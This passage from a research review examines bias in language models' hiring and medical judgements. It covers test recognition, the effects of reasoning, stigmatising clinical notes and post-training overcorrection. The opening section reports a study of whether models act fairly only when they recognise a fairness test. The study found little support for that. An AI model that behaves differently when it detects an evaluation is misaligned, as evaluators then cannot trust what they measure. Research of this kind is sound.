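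Vohra and Ravikiran later showed the models the requests they had received and asked what the purpose had been. The models described 89% of the undisguised requests as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. If the models' fairness depended on recognising the test, bias should have appeared in the disguised version. In hiring, the average difference between Black and White applicants was 0.008 rank positions (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.060). None of the study's 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

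This is evidence against the idea that models override stereotypes only when they recognize a test, at least for names in hiring. The results for loans and patients were less precise. Names are also a weak cue to race, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not check how well the models inferred race from them. The models might have had no stereotype to override in this task, or they might have avoided bias without being able to describe the purpose of the request afterwards.

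The researchers switched reasoning off wherever they could. When each application was rated separately, Black job applicants had an advantage of only 0.047 points on a five-point scale, which was not reliable after the correction. In an exploratory rerun of two models with reasoning on, the advantage moved closer to zero. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of trained reasoning on hiring decisions, but there was hardly any bias to reduce.

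### Patient cases and medical notes

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of patients with 18 medical conditions, then compared the patients' race and sex with American statistics. For the typical condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. An earlier study of GPT-4 found an excess of 15 points.

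The larger figures do not show that reasoning made the stereotyping worse. GPT-4 is a different model, and Docking and colleagues took its results from the earlier publication instead of running it alongside the others. The task can also exaggerate small differences. If 55% of patients with a disease are women and a model always describes the most typical patient, every patient it describes will be a woman, even if the model has learned the correct percentage.

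The reasoning text suggests something like this happened. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly used associations between diseases and groups to choose a patient, without citing any figures, so it was not overriding them. The patients were invented, and the study did not test whether the models would diagnose or treat real ones differently.

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, gave ten models a medical version of the word association test, with words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant". DeepSeek's reasoning model had an average bias score of 0.32, compared with 0.47 for its standard chat model. Jia and colleagues report that reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias, but a drop of about a third doesn't show that reasoning has no effect. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models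 were trained differently.

In Jia and colleagues' results for DeepSeek's chat model, higher association scores went with fewer discriminatory choices in all six categories, although they write in their abstract that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices. For gender, the odds ratio was 0.055. If half the decisions after a balanced word list were discriminatory, only about 5% of those after a fully stereotyped list would be. Bai and colleagues had found the opposite relationship in GPT-4.

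Jia and colleagues suggest that obvious bias triggers a safety response, which would resemble override. But coding one of the variables in reverse would produce the same pattern, and elsewhere in the paper they describe gender stereotypes as passing directly into medical advice. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the result is poor evidence that reasoning either removes stereotypes or overrides them.

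A third study did vary trained reasoning within the same models. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models responded to stigmatising language about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. For example, a neutral note that a patient "still has 10/10 pain" was changed to say that he "is insisting" his pain is 10/10. The medical facts stayed the same, but the models generally recommended less intensive treatment. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, sex or age.

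For each disease, Huang and colleagues took the model most affected by stigmatising wording and raised its reasoning from off, or the lowest setting, to high. The effect on treatment shrank but did not disappear, and more reasoning hardly helped Gemini when the notes on cirrhosis contained many such phrases. Because the weights stayed the same, this is the best test of trained reasoning among the medical studies. It may overstate the benefit, since models chosen for extreme results often give less extreme ones when tested again. One of the four models, Llama 4, is also not a trained reasoning model, so it is unclear what the higher setting changed.

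Reasoning barely improved the models' answers to a questionnaire about the patient, which asked, for example, how much they respected him and whether he was likely to exaggerate his pain. The decisions became fairer even so, which suggests that reasoning overrode the stereotype rather than removing it. But the questionnaire doesn't measure the models' hidden states. Also, a note that calls a patient non-compliant is some evidence that he will be non-compliant, so a negative answer doesn't necessarily reflect a stereotype.

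In another condition, the models used definitions of the kinds of stigmatising language to rewrite the notes neutrally, then made their decisions using their own versions. This worked less well than reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify such language even though it influences them. If so, reasoning may have helped by focusing the models on the medical facts rather than by noticing the bias, much as extra time helped Axt and Lai's participants.

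### When models favour the disadvantaged group

The preference for Black and female applicants that Karvonen and Marks found is common in recent studies. Arcuschin and colleagues found 22 cases of gender bias that the models' reasoning did not mention, all favouring women, and 21 of racial or ethnic bias, all favouring minorities. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that OpenAI's models went from favouring White applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 to favouring Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no detectable gap in 2026. Both papers suggest that models may have overcorrected after post-training taught them to avoid disadvantaging minorities.

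Overcorrection goes in the opposite direction from the stereotype, like Claude's below-zero scores on the word association test, but it doesn't necessarily mean that an active stereotype was overridden. Ruth could add a point to every older applicant's rating as a matter of policy, without "slow with computers" ever coming to mind.

If the push corrects a bias learned from text, models should be biased against these groups before post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested this by comparing ten models before and after post-training. The earlier versions already slightly favoured women and Black applicants, so on this test there was no bias against these groups to correct. The later versions favoured them about five times as strongly.

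Qualifications also had little effect on the earlier models' decisions. Post-training multiplied the weight of every qualification by about 3.4 to 4.5, almost as much as it multiplied the two advantages. Much of the increase in the advantages may therefore come from models starting to do the task properly, which made a small existing preference visible.

A correction aimed at a stereotype should also help women most in jobs that people associate with men. Wang and colleagues found that post-training increased the female advantage more in better-paid and larger occupations, but otherwise its effects were mostly uniform. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found a similar pattern in stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not state. After the last stage of post-training, the odds that a model made the worker a woman were 3.14 times as high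 as before, but the differences between stereotypically male and female occupations persisted.

Suppose a model originally made 20% of engineers and 80% of nurses women. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise these figures to about 44% and 93%. Women would now be the majority across the two jobs combined, but the model would still associate nursing with women much more than engineering. A model can therefore favor women on average even when nothing has removed, prevented or overridden its stereotype.

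Post-training does not help every disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues found that it made the penalty for disabled applicants about two and a half times as large. In the one family of models whose training data they could inspect, the safety examples mentioned disability less often than race or gender, and less often included arguments for disabled people's equality. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) also found small shifts towards Black and female applicants after post-training, but a shift against applicants over 40. The 63-year-old woman applying to Ruth and Daniel's firm might gain from a model's preference for women and lose because of her age.

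The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score applicants of different races. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models gave non-White applicants higher scores when the advertisement used inclusive language. When the wording subtly favoured an in-group, Mistral's model scored them 1.27 points lower than White applicants. The preference seems to depend on cues in the prompt, as it would if models only overrode stereotypes, but the models could also be responding to inclusive wording as a sign of what the employer wants.

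Reasoning sometimes reduces these preferences too. A short rationale removed the advantage for Black applicants in Karvonen and Marks's Meta version, and trained reasoning moved the much smaller advantage in Vohra and Ravikiran's study towards zero. Black applicants were already ahead in both cases, so the improvement cannot have come from overriding a stereotype that held them back. Arcuschin and colleagues propose checking whether models favour women as much for stereotypically female jobs, such as nursing, as for stereotypically male ones, such as engineering. Running that test with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning weakens the link between gender and particular jobs or only changes a general preference for women.
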